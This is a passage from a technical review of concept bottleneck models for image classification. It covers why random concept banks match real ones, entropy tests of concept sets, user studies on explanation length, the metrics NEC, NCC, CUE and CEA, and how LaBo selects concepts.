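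Another list was relevant but repetitive, with each phrase made of one to three random colours followed by "wings". These phrases classified better than random words when there were few concepts but worse when there were many, even though wing colour is relevant to birds and the random words are not. In a large bank, variety among the phrases seems to matter more than whether they describe the picture.

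### Why d scores contain the whole embedding

Scores along d directions preserve everything in a d-dimensional image embedding as long as none of the directions is a linear combination of the others. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases preserve this information because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

Random phrases can preserve all the information in an image embedding if there are as many phrases as the embedding has numbers. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, "stapler" points in the direction (1, 0), "Tuesday" points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The photograph scores 0.8 for "stapler" and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for "Tuesday". The embedding can be recovered from these scores and the two directions, since its first number is 0.8 and its second is (0.96 − 0.6 ×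 0.8)/0.8 = 0.6. For an embedding with 512 numbers, 512 phrases give 512 equations in 512 unknowns, which can be solved in the same way. The final layer can then compute anything that a linear classifier could compute from the embedding, whatever the phrases mean.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a theorem that also covers smaller banks. Let z be the embedding, and let f(z) = wᵀz + b be any linear function of it, such as one class's total in a classifier without concepts. Replace the concept layer with a k × d matrix of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the final layer approximate f as well as it can from the resulting k scores. The expected squared error E(k) then satisfies

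E(k) ≤ λmax(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d.

Here λmax is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. The theorem assumes that the embeddings vary at least a little in every direction.

The factor 1 − k/d comes from a symmetry argument. The final layer can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the k random directions. That space is equally likely to be oriented any way, so on average it captures a fraction k/d of w's squared length. The missing part has squared length (1 − k/d)‖w‖², and along it the embeddings vary by at most λmax. For d = 512, the bound takes these values:

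| Random concepts | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, as a multiple of λmax‖w‖² | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The theorem explains the match at 512, but not why 256 random phrases did nearly as well. The bound treats the embeddings as if they varied as much in every direction as they do in their most variable one. Suppose their average variance over all directions is a tenth of λmax. The variance of a typical class total is then about 0.1 × λmax‖w‖², which is also the error of a model that ignores the photograph and always outputs the average. The bound for 256 concepts is five times larger, so in this case it doesn't guarantee that they do any better than that model.

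### Why far fewer than d can be enough

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of small random banks by noting that embeddings tend to vary in far fewer than d ways. Similarly, each point on a flat, tilted sheet of glass in a room has three coordinates, but two measurements are enough to locate it if we know how the sheet is tilted.

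In general, suppose all embeddings lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace. Each embedding can then be written as a = Uz, where z holds m numbers and the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1. A random concept layer P turns it into K scores, c = PUz. If K is at least m, a random P makes the matrix PU reversible with probability 1, and

a = U(PU)†c,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by PU. Every step is linear, so an ordinary final layer can do it. If m were 100, then 100 random concepts would hold everything in a 512-number embedding, and the names of the concepts would make no difference to the accuracy.

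Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface, not on a flat one. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues use an extension of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how well random projections preserve distances. The number of projections required is proportional to m and to 1/ε², where ε is the distortion allowed in the distances, but grows only with the logarithm of d. Halving the allowed distortion therefore requires four times as many projections. The curved case also needs a flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, to undo the curvature. Most CBMs have a linear final layer, so the flat case is the relevant one for them, though it holds only approximately. Both cases assume that the embeddings are low-dimensional, and Schmalwasser and colleagues note that there may be exceptions.

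Experiments on CIFAR-100 tested the argument, using the image network from a version of CLIP as the backbone. Each run froze a random concept layer and trained only the linear final layer. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy climbed towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and a linear decoder trained to reconstruct the embedding from the random scores made smaller errors. CBMs with real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. The real concepts came from GPT-3.5, a graph of everyday knowledge, and a collection of images labelled with objects and textures. The results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a set of synthetic shapes.

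### Two linear layers make one

In the models of Yan and colleagues, CLIP's text network fixes the direction of each concept. Label-free CBMs train the concept layer, but that doesn't make the concept names matter more. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the concept layer and the final layer each multiply their input by a matrix, W_c and W_f, the prediction is W_f W_c f(x), where f(x) is the embedding. W_f W_c is itself a matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the embedding.

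The final layer can compute the same class total from different concepts by changing its weights. For example, suppose the embedding is (x₁, x₂) and the best total for some class is −x₁. If the concept scores are x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ + 4x₂, weights of 2 and −1 give −x₁. If the scores are x₁ − x₂ and x₂, weights of −1 and −1 also give −x₁.

Tapli and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One concept bank consisted of random strings of letters, and another of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". The models reached over 85% accuracy with either bank.

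They call this the linearity problem, but linearity alone doesn't make a model's concepts meaningless, since two linear layers would collapse into one matrix even if the concepts were measured perfectly. The size of the bank also matters. The product of the two matrices can't have a higher rank than the number of concepts, so four random strings would not have reached 85%. Their random list had 2,500 strings, while the ResNet-50 backbone outputs 2,048 numbers, so the number of concepts was above d in this experiment too.

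### What a ReLU changes

To address this, Tapli and colleagues make the concept layer non-linear. Their framework, CBM-Suite, computes the concept scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Their abstract places the non-linear step after the concept scores, but the method section and the experiments place it between the linear layers. They train these layers to reproduce the scores of an image-text model (SAIL in this experiment), then train a linear final layer on top.

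Replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points when the model uses the ReLU, but makes almost no difference without it. Accuracy also varies more between training runs when the concepts are irrelevant.

Even with the ReLU, the final layer merges with the linear layer just before it, which leaves a linear classifier on the hidden units behind the ReLU. The algebra therefore doesn't support Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. However, those units were fitted to the concept scores, and units fitted to the scores of random strings apparently keep less of the information that separates the classes. They still keep some of it. The model with real concepts reaches about 85% accuracy, so the one with random strings must still reach about 60%, where guessing would give 1%.

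The ReLU also costs accuracy when the concepts are good. To recover some of it, Tapli and colleagues use distillation: besides learning the correct labels, the final layer learns to imitate the outputs of a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings. That classifier reaches 91.30% on ImageNet100. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* separates the two effects:

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
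|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The model loses 5.7 points with the ReLU, and distillation recovers 3.3 of them. But the teacher uses no concepts, so imitating it rewards the model for any information that leaks through the scores. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

Tapli and colleagues' comparisons with earlier systems mostly reflect differences in the backbone. On CUB, they report 86.73% accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 74.31% for label-free CBM. Srivastava and colleagues report 76.70% for a ResNet-18 trained on CUB with no bottleneck at all. A concept layer is unlikely to raise its backbone's accuracy by ten points, so Tapli and colleagues presumably started from a better-trained one. Accuracy also followed the backbone closely on ImageNet100. When they replaced ResNet-50 with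 a stronger network, Perception Encoder, accuracy rose from 91.30% to 96.56% for the linear classifier without concepts and from 90.12% to 96.14% for the CBM with scores from SigLIP, another image-text model.

### Testing a concept set by its entropy

Because accuracy is a poor guide, Tapli and colleagues also propose judging a concept set before training anything. If the concepts suit the images, a few should stand out in each picture. The test takes an image's 100 highest concept scores, after rescaling, and turns them into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ that add up to 1, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. It then averages the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, over all images. The entropy reaches its maximum of ln 100, about 4.605, when all 100 concepts score the same. Lower values mean that fewer concepts dominate.

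The table gives their results with SAIL's scores. The number in brackets is e raised to the power of the entropy, which is the equivalent number of equally strong concepts.

| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 (39) | 4.305 (74) | 3.077 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.504 (90) | 4.491 (89) | 4.505 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.565 (96) | 4.553 (95) | 4.566 (96) |

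On ImageNet100 and Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the relevant concepts are easy to distinguish from irrelevant ones. On CUB, the relevant concepts are human-annotated attributes, and their entropy is only 0.19 below that of the Roman law concepts and 0.30 below the maximum.

Part of that small gap may come from the sizes of the lists. Tapli and colleagues always use the top 100 scores so that they can compare sets of different sizes, but 100 is more than a quarter of the 370 concepts in their CUB set and only 4% of the 2,500 random strings. Scores in the top quarter of a list are more spread out than those in the top 4%, which lowers the entropy. If the scores were random draws from a standard normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.42 for a list of 370 and about 4.51 for a list of 2,500. On ImageNet100, the relevant list is longer, with 4,751 concepts,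 so list size can't explain its advantage there.

The test also depends heavily on the model that supplies the scores. Most CBMs use CLIP, and with CLIP the bird attributes get an entropy of 4.456 on CUB while Roman law gets 4.422, according to the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Lower entropy counts as better, so Roman law does better than the bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues tried four image-text models on three datasets, and Roman law did better than the relevant concepts in 4 of the 12 combinations.

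They also tried using entropy to remove random words from a concept bank. They mixed CUB attributes with random words, which made up 25% of the set, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. That description can't be quite right, because random removal from such a set should pick random words about 25% of the time. The figures make more sense as the share of the random words that had been removed by the end. If so, the entropy method removed only 1.3 times as many random words as random removal did, and left more than four fifths of them in the bank.

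A good entropy score means that a few concepts stand out in each image, but it doesn't establish that the bank can distinguish between species, because the same few concepts could stand out for two of them.

### When accuracy does measure the concepts

Accuracy is less informative about the quality of a concept bank when the bank is large relative to d, the embedding dimension. LaBo uses 10,000 concepts for CUB, almost 20 times the 512 dimensions of the small CLIP's embedding. At that size, high accuracy mainly reflects a good backbone, and random words would probably do about as well. Below d, accuracy doesn't become informative at any fixed size, because the threshold depends on how many ways the embeddings really vary. The practical solution is to train a random bank of the same size on the same backbone and compare the two accuracies. On CUB, random words reach 96% of the GPT-3 concepts'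 accuracy when each bank has 512 concepts, but only 19% when each has four.

Accuracy can also be informative when training images are scarce or differ from the test images. In *A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets*, Luyten and van der Schaar found that CBMs with well-chosen concepts were more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the embeddings, particularly in those conditions. A large bank of random words can only preserve information already in the embedding, so outperforming a classifier trained on the embedding suggests that the choice of concepts helped.

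Random words may still classify well in a small bank, however, if the class labels have shaped the concept scores. VLG-CBM trains its concept layer on labels from an object detector, and it asks the detector only about concepts that the language model listed for the photograph's own species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test that replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with "bird" and a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza", but kept each species' share of the list. As with the exclusive concepts in PS-CBM, the concept layer could then learn to recognise a species under any name. In the examples shown, the model predicted the right species from one or two of these concepts. The low accuracy of random words in small banks is therefore reassuring only when the scores are computed without the class labels, as CLIP's are.

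## How is the number of concepts weighed against accuracy?

Keeping a concept bank small does little for accuracy, so the reason to do it has to be that it helps people who read the explanations. One user study has compared concept lists of different lengths, and later papers cite it for a limit of 32 concepts. Researchers have also proposed several formulas for judging accuracy and the number of concepts together, but these count different things and can rank the same models differently.

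### How many concepts can people use?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of them saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see. As they ticked, the screen updated a total for each of four types of scene, and they then guessed which type a model had predicted. The researchers picked photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would give the model's prediction the highest total. Another group saw no concepts, only example images for each type of scene.

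| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of visible concepts ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the participants' ticks gave the model's prediction the highest total. With longer lists, participants took more time per photograph but less per concept (about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 with 8), and they missed more of the concepts. Yet list length made almost no difference to how often their ticks favored the model's prediction, perhaps because a single mistake matters less on a longer list.

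Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each one matched the model's predictions. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts in an explanation. That was the longest list they asked participants to tick, and their results don't show a threshold there. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. If anything, 32 may be too many. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, participants given 32 concepts saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

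Later papers have treated these numbers as more certain than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls 32 a strict upper bound and reports that 8 concepts gave the highest accuracy. But accuracy was only 1.2 points higher with 8 concepts than with 32, and the standard deviation in each group was over 20 points.

Newer studies have mostly fixed the number of concepts instead of varying it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used only six in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, citing the 2023 study as a reason. Their 705 participants either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. Some had no help, some saw the model's predicted label, and some saw both the label and the model's six concepts. One of the groups that saw the concepts could also change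 them. The model classified 80% of the items correctly.

| Participants' accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Showing the concepts with the label helped little, and none of the differences from the label-only group was statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding those people raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. The remaining participants may just have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference for the emails. Six concepts can apparently help when the task is unfamiliar, the concepts are easy to see, and people actually use them. The study can't show whether twelve would have worked better or worse.

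The number of concepts also matters less if most of them are wrong. *Clarity* (2026) describes a study in which people saw up to 70 concepts and used them to judge whether the model was right. In one example from a dataset of scenes, one method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, while another selected 54, 11 of them correct.

### Counting the weights for each class

Srivastava and colleagues measure the size of an explanation by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class. For C classes and k concepts,

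NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0},

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the invented example with the cardinal, all three species have non-zero weights on all three concepts, so the NEC is 3.

To compare models fairly, Srivastava and colleagues bring them all to the same NEC and then measure accuracy. For a sparse final layer, the procedure is as follows:

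1. Train the layer with a very strong penalty on its weights, so that almost all of them are zero.
2. Weaken the penalty in small steps, saving the weights each time.
3. Take the saved version whose NEC is closest to the target.
4. Set its smallest weights to zero until the NEC is exactly right.

They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average accuracy across NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They chose 5 so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. LM4CV has a dense final layer, so they control its NEC by changing the size of the concept bank. The results in the table use CLIP RN50 as the backbone. The random model has a concept layer with random weights.

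| | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer | 25.37% | 40.13% | 18.04% |
| LM4CV | 3.63% | 15.25% | 3.77% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.35% | 52.70% | 52.88% |
| LaBo | 41.97% | 59.27% | 24.27% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 66.03% | 59.74% |

In the VLG-CBM paper's own comparison, VLG-CBM has the highest accuracy throughout and loses the least when the limit on the number of concepts is tight. LaBo and label-free CBM have reasonable accuracy without a limit but lose much more of it under a tight one.

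Printing only a model's five largest contributions gives a short explanation without retraining, but it can omit concepts that the prediction depends on. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights for each species and deleting the rest. This changed 49% of label-free CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's, so five concepts don't adequately explain how those models decide. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but that version already had an average of five weights per species, so there was little to delete.

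Crowdworkers also compared explanations that each used five concepts. On a scale where 3 means equally reasonable and 5 means that VLG-CBM's explanation is strongly more reasonable, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against label-free CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. The crowdworkers mildly preferred VLG-CBM's concepts, but this doesn't show that five is the right number.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a low NEC also limits leakage, since the random layer does badly at an NEC of 5. But this depends on the backbone. When a ResNet-18 trained on CUB replaces CLIP, the random layer reaches 68.91% at an NEC of 5, far above label-free CBM's 53.51% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.79%. A network trained to recognise these 200 species has presumably already separated them in its embeddings, and the classifier can use whichever five of the random layer's 512 units work best for each species. A low NEC therefore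 keeps explanations short without ensuring that the concepts mean anything.

### Counting what matters in each image

A fixed NEC can be too restrictive for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 15 non-zero weights, so the model can use at most 15 concepts. That may be too few if the images within a class vary a lot. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives the example of pineapples, which appear in ImageNet both peeled and growing in a field. The model needs concepts for both, but only some of them apply to any one photograph.

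In that paper, De Santis, Tong and colleagues propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts contributions in each image instead of weights. For one image and one class, let uⱼ be the absolute value of concept j's score times its weight. Sort these from largest to smallest, and count how many it takes to reach a share τ of their sum:

min{κ : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ Σⱼ uⱼ}.

NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

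In the cardinal example, the contributions to the goldfinch's total have absolute values of 2.7, 1.2 and 0.2. The first two make up 3.9 of 4.1, or just over 95%, so the goldfinch's concept count is 2. The count is 3 for both the cardinal and the tanager. The NCC for this photograph is (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.67, compared with an NEC of 3.

When τ is 1, NCC includes every non-zero contribution, so it equals NEC unless some concept scores are exactly zero. In this sense NCC generalises NEC. Lowering τ can only reduce NCC, so an NCC of 5 is a looser limit than an NEC of 5, and accuracies under the two limits aren't directly comparable. On CUB, for example, label-free CBM with nearly the same ResNet-18 backbone reaches 58.08% at an NCC of 5 and 53.51% at an NEC of 5.

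Changing the measure doesn't solve the leakage problem either. The class labels shape VLG-CBM's concept scores, so even with random words it comes close to the accuracy of an ordinary network at an NCC of only about 1.5. When De Santis and colleagues checked every concept on every image instead, VLG-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5 was 69.12%, still 11 points above label-free CBM. So at least some of its advantage doesn't come from this label leakage.

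### Why the length of the words can matter

NEC and NCC leave accuracy as a separate number. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine accuracy and size into a single score, the concept utilization efficiency:

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy/(N × L).

N is the number of concepts in the bank, and L is the average number of letters in a concept. Shang and colleagues include L because a long phrase can hold several concepts. For example, "Small, black insect with six legs" could be split into "small", "black", "insect" and "leg", which other classes could reuse. Without L, a researcher could shrink the bank by joining concepts.

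But counting letters is a crude way to measure how many ideas a model uses. Renaming a concept from "red" to "scarlet" without changing its scores would lower the model's CUE but leave its predictions the same. This effect is large enough to determine which model has the higher CUE. The table uses Shang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, including those for their own model, Res-CBM. PCBM takes its concepts from a graph of everyday knowledge. The last column leaves out concept length.

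| | Accuracy | Concepts | Letters per concept | CUE | 100 × accuracy/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 80.44% | 175 | 9 | 5.11 | 0.46 |
| Res-CBM | 88.03% | 247 | 7 | 5.09 | 0.36 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77% | 143 | 12 | 5.06 | 0.61 |
| LaBo, 10 per class | 84.89% | 100 | 27 | 3.14 | 0.85 |

LaBo ranks last by CUE, but it would rank first if CUE didn't count the letters in the concepts. *PCBEAR* (2025), which recognises actions in videos from body poses, had to use the version of CUE without the letter count because its concepts have no text.

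Dividing by the number of concepts also penalizes additional concepts very harshly. PCBM has the best CUE in the table but the lowest accuracy, almost eight points below Res-CBM. A model with "red" as its only concept that guesses at random among the ten classes would get a CUE of 10,000 × 0.1/(1 × 3), or about 333, which no useful model could match.

### Concept-efficient accuracy

Zhao and colleagues object that CUE has no clear upper limit and depends on the wording, and that NEC requires changes to the training. Their alternative, concept-efficient accuracy (CEA), needs only a finished model's accuracy, the number of concepts m and the number of classes l:

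CEA = ACC/(logₖ m)^β, with k = ⌈log₂ l⌉.

Here k is the smallest number of yes/no concepts that could separate the classes. A model with exactly k concepts receives no penalty to its accuracy, because logₖ k = 1. The exponent β sets the size of the penalty for extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25.

CUB has 200 species, so k is 8. LaBo has 10,000 concepts, and log₈ 10,000 is about 4.43. Raising this to the power of 0.25 gives 1.45, and dividing LaBo's accuracy of 66.8% by 1.45 gives a CEA of about 46. PS-CBM, which merges concepts with similar scores, has an accuracy of 70.1% and a CEA of 53.3, so its divisor must be 70.1/53.3, or 1.315. The fourth power of 1.315 is 2.99, so PS-CBM has about 8^2.99 concepts, or roughly 500.

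The penalty for using more concepts is mild. On CUB, a model's score is 84% of its accuracy with a bank of 64 concepts, 76% with 512, and 69% with 10,000. A model with 512 concepts and 70% accuracy therefore ties with one that has 10,000 concepts and 77% accuracy. This penalty is far too lenient for anyone who thinks a person should be able to read the whole bank.

A larger β strengthens the penalty and can change which model ranks first. Res-CBM has an accuracy of 59.1% on CUB and a CEA of 46.9, which implies about 190 concepts. The table compares it with LaBo and PS-CBM for other values of β.

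| β | LaBo | Res-CBM | PS-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 66.8 | 59.1 | 70.1 |
| 0.2 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 56.3 |
| 0.25 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 15.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 |

LaBo has a higher CEA than Res-CBM when β is 0.2, but a lower one when β is 0.25. PS-CBM's lead over Res-CBM is less sensitive to β, since Res-CBM doesn't catch up until β is about 1. A ranking by CEA is convincing only if it holds across a range of β values.

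CEA also breaks down when there are few classes or concepts. With two classes, k = log₂ 2 = 1, and a logarithm to base 1 is undefined, so Bogani and colleagues' models for emails and sparrows have no CEA. With four classes, k is 2, and the CEA of a bank of 512 concepts is only 58% of its accuracy, compared with 76% for 200 classes. If a bank has fewer than k concepts, the divisor is below 1 and the CEA is higher than the accuracy. With a single concept, the divisor is zero and the CEA is undefined.

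Like CUE, CEA doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. On CUB, Yan and colleagues' 512 random phrases have a CEA of 49.2, compared with 51.4 for their 512 GPT-3 concepts, so the random phrases look almost as efficient as the real concepts.

### Should the limit apply to each class or to the whole bank?

CUE and CEA penalise a large concept bank, while NEC allows one as long as each class uses only a few concepts from it. This difference reflects a disagreement about what makes a model readable. Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of concepts per class, whereas Yan and colleagues, who built LM4CV, limit the size of the whole bank.

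One argument for a limit per class is that 200 species have many different features, and some of the most useful apply to only a few species. When VLG-CBM recognises a bobolink, the largest contribution comes from the concept "black v on the back". A bank of 32 concepts for all species has little room for concepts this specific. Also, someone who wants to know why the model predicted a bobolink doesn't need to see the concepts for the other 199 species.

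When Srivastava and colleagues cut LM4CV's bank to five concepts, its explanations for three quite different birds all list the same five, including "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species". None of this is a fair test of LM4CV as Yan and colleagues use it, because telling 200 species apart takes at least eight yes/no concepts. The runs may also have gone badly, since LM4CV averages 15.25% across banks of 5 to 30 concepts, while Yan and colleagues report 24.28% with only eight, using the same version of CLIP. Zhao and colleagues instead gave LM4CV an average of 873 concepts, so neither comparison shows how well it performs with a bank of 32.

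The case for limiting the bank is strongest when someone has to check the whole model. A person can look through 32 concepts and test whether each score detects the concept it is named after, but a model for 200 species with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 non-zero weights, which could involve hundreds of different concepts. The user study also supports limiting the bank, because all four types of scene shared its lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts. Its results therefore apply to the total number of concepts a person has to consider, and don't show that people can cope with a large bank if each class uses only a few.

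A prediction also depends on more than the winning class's concepts, because the model compares that class's total with every other class's. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted the concepts that affect at least one class's total for a given image. Label-free CBM has only about 35 non-zero weights per class on ImageNet, but an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts affected at least one total. On CUB, practically all 212 did. A user who asks why the model didn't choose another species has to look at that species' concepts too, and a user who wants to correct a mistake may need to change a concept that the explanation didn't list.

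Limiting the size of the bank also protects against leakage better than limiting the number of weights per class, at least when the class labels haven't influenced the scores. Random phrases do badly in a bank of four, while the random layer with 512 units still gets 68.91% accuracy with five weights per species. Five concepts from a large bank may well be enough for a reader who wants one prediction explained, provided someone else has already checked the bank.

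A model can also have many concepts available but use only a few for each image. Schrodi and colleagues built one that chooses from 3,000 concepts on ImageNet and uses an average of 21 per image across all classes. Its accuracy is 79.03%, compared with 78.09% for label-free CBM. However, its concepts come from the backbone's activations rather than a language model, so they have no names until someone works out what they mean.

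## How is a small set of fixed size chosen from thousands of candidates?

There are more than 10⁹² ways to choose 32 concepts from a pool of 10,000, so nobody can try them all. Later work mostly builds on three systems from 2022 and 2023, none of which determines how many concepts a task needs. LaBo adds concepts one at a time, always taking the one that most improves a score. LM4CV first learns what the ideal concepts would measure, then looks for phrases that closely match them. Label-free CBM keeps nearly every concept that passes its filters but limits each class to a few.

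### LaBo: distinctive and varied concepts for each class

LaBo works on one class at a time. For class y it has a pool S_y of phrases that GPT-3 wrote about that class, and it looks for the set C_y of k phrases with the highest value of

F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum rewards discriminability by adding up D(c) over the chosen phrases c. To compute D(c), Yang and colleagues average the phrase's CLIP scores over the training images of each class, then divide each average by the sum of the averages to get that class's share p. D(c) is Σ p ln p, the negative of the entropy. It is 0 if one class has the entire share and −ln N if N classes have equal shares.

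The second sum measures how well the chosen phrases cover the pool. For every phrase s in the pool, it adds the text similarity φ between s and the most similar chosen phrase. A set scores well if every phrase in the pool closely resembles at least one chosen phrase.

In an invented example with three species, the pool for the northern cardinal has four phrases. One of them, "pointed crest", has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives D = −0.64.

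| Phrase | D | Similarity to "pointed crest" | to "tall crest" | to "red plumage" | to "two wings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointed crest | −0.64 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| tall crest | −0.72 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| red plumage | −0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| two wings | −1.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Let α = β = 1 and k = 2. The greedy method repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F the most. The table shows each phrase's gain in coverage plus its D.

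| Phrase | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|
| pointed crest | 2.6 − 0.64 = **1.96** | already chosen |
| tall crest | 2.6 − 0.72 = 1.88 | 0.1 − 0.72 = −0.62 |
| red plumage | 2.3 − 0.95 = 1.35 | 0.8 − 0.95 = **−0.15** |
| two wings | 2.1 − 1.10 = 1.00 | 0.8 − 1.10 = −0.30 |

The selected concepts are "pointed crest" and "red plumage". Selecting for discriminability alone would have included both crest concepts. With coverage as the only criterion, "red plumage" would tie with "two wings", even though every bird has two wings and the concept doesn't help tell them apart.

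"Tall crest" would add 2.6 to the coverage of an empty set but adds only 0.1 once "pointed crest" is there. This is an example of diminishing returns, where an item never adds more to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. Functions with this property are called submodular. If such a function also starts at zero and never falls when an item is added, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

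Yang and colleagues say that adding a phrase never lowers their function F, but it can, because D(c) is always zero or negative. In the example, the second phrase lowers F from 1.96 to 1.81. Adding ln N to every D(c) makes them all non-negative, and the guarantee then holds as long as the text similarities aren't negative. Because every set has exactly k phrases, this changes neither the greedy picks nor the best set, though it means the second phrase now raises F by 0.95 instead of lowering it by 0.15. The objective can therefore compare sets of the same size, but whether one more concept seems worth adding depends on an arbitrary constant.

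The selection is also sensitive to the weights α and β. CLIP's average scores differ little between classes, so discriminability has little effect unless α is large. For example, if the averages for 200 species have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.02, D(c) is about −5.293, compared with −5.298 for a phrase that fits every species equally. Yang and colleagues tune both weights for each dataset on held-out images.

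### How much LaBo's selection helps

Yang and colleagues compared their objective with simpler rules, using the same bank size. The table shows mean accuracy over eleven datasets.

| Selection rule | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the class's pool | 59.24% | 85.06% |
| Highest similarity to the class's images | 54.59% | 84.88% |
| Coverage only | 59.73% | 85.60% |
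| Discriminability only | 60.99% | 85.31% |
| Both | 63.03% | 85.71% |

The objective helps when training images are scarce. With the full training set, it beats a random draw from the same pool by less than one percentage point, which is unsurprising because the banks are so large that even random words would probably classify well. The quota could be much smaller, since mean accuracy with the full training set is 78.95% with one concept per class, 84.66% with ten and 85.71% with fifty.

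Selection also made CLIP's matches between concepts and images less accurate. Annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP scored highest for each concept and marked those that the concept described. Averaged over the datasets, they marked 14.1% of the images for LaBo's concepts and 22.5% for randomly selected ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that their objective favours more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

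LaBo's banks contain redundant concepts because the coverage term looks at only one class's pool at a time. Selecting "red plumage" for the cardinal does not lower the value of "bright red feathers" for the scarlet tanager. The discriminability term considers how well a phrase fits other classes' images, but not which phrases those classes already have. Yang and colleagues select class by class so that every class gets the same number of relevant concepts. When Zhao and colleagues reran LaBo with the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, its banks averaged 8,241 concepts, 50 times the average number of classes, so LaBo had merged nothing across classes.

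### LM4CV: learn the directions, then find the words

Yan and colleagues choose concepts for all the classes together. Since each concept is a direction in CLIP's embedding space, they first let training find K useful directions, whether or not any words describe them:

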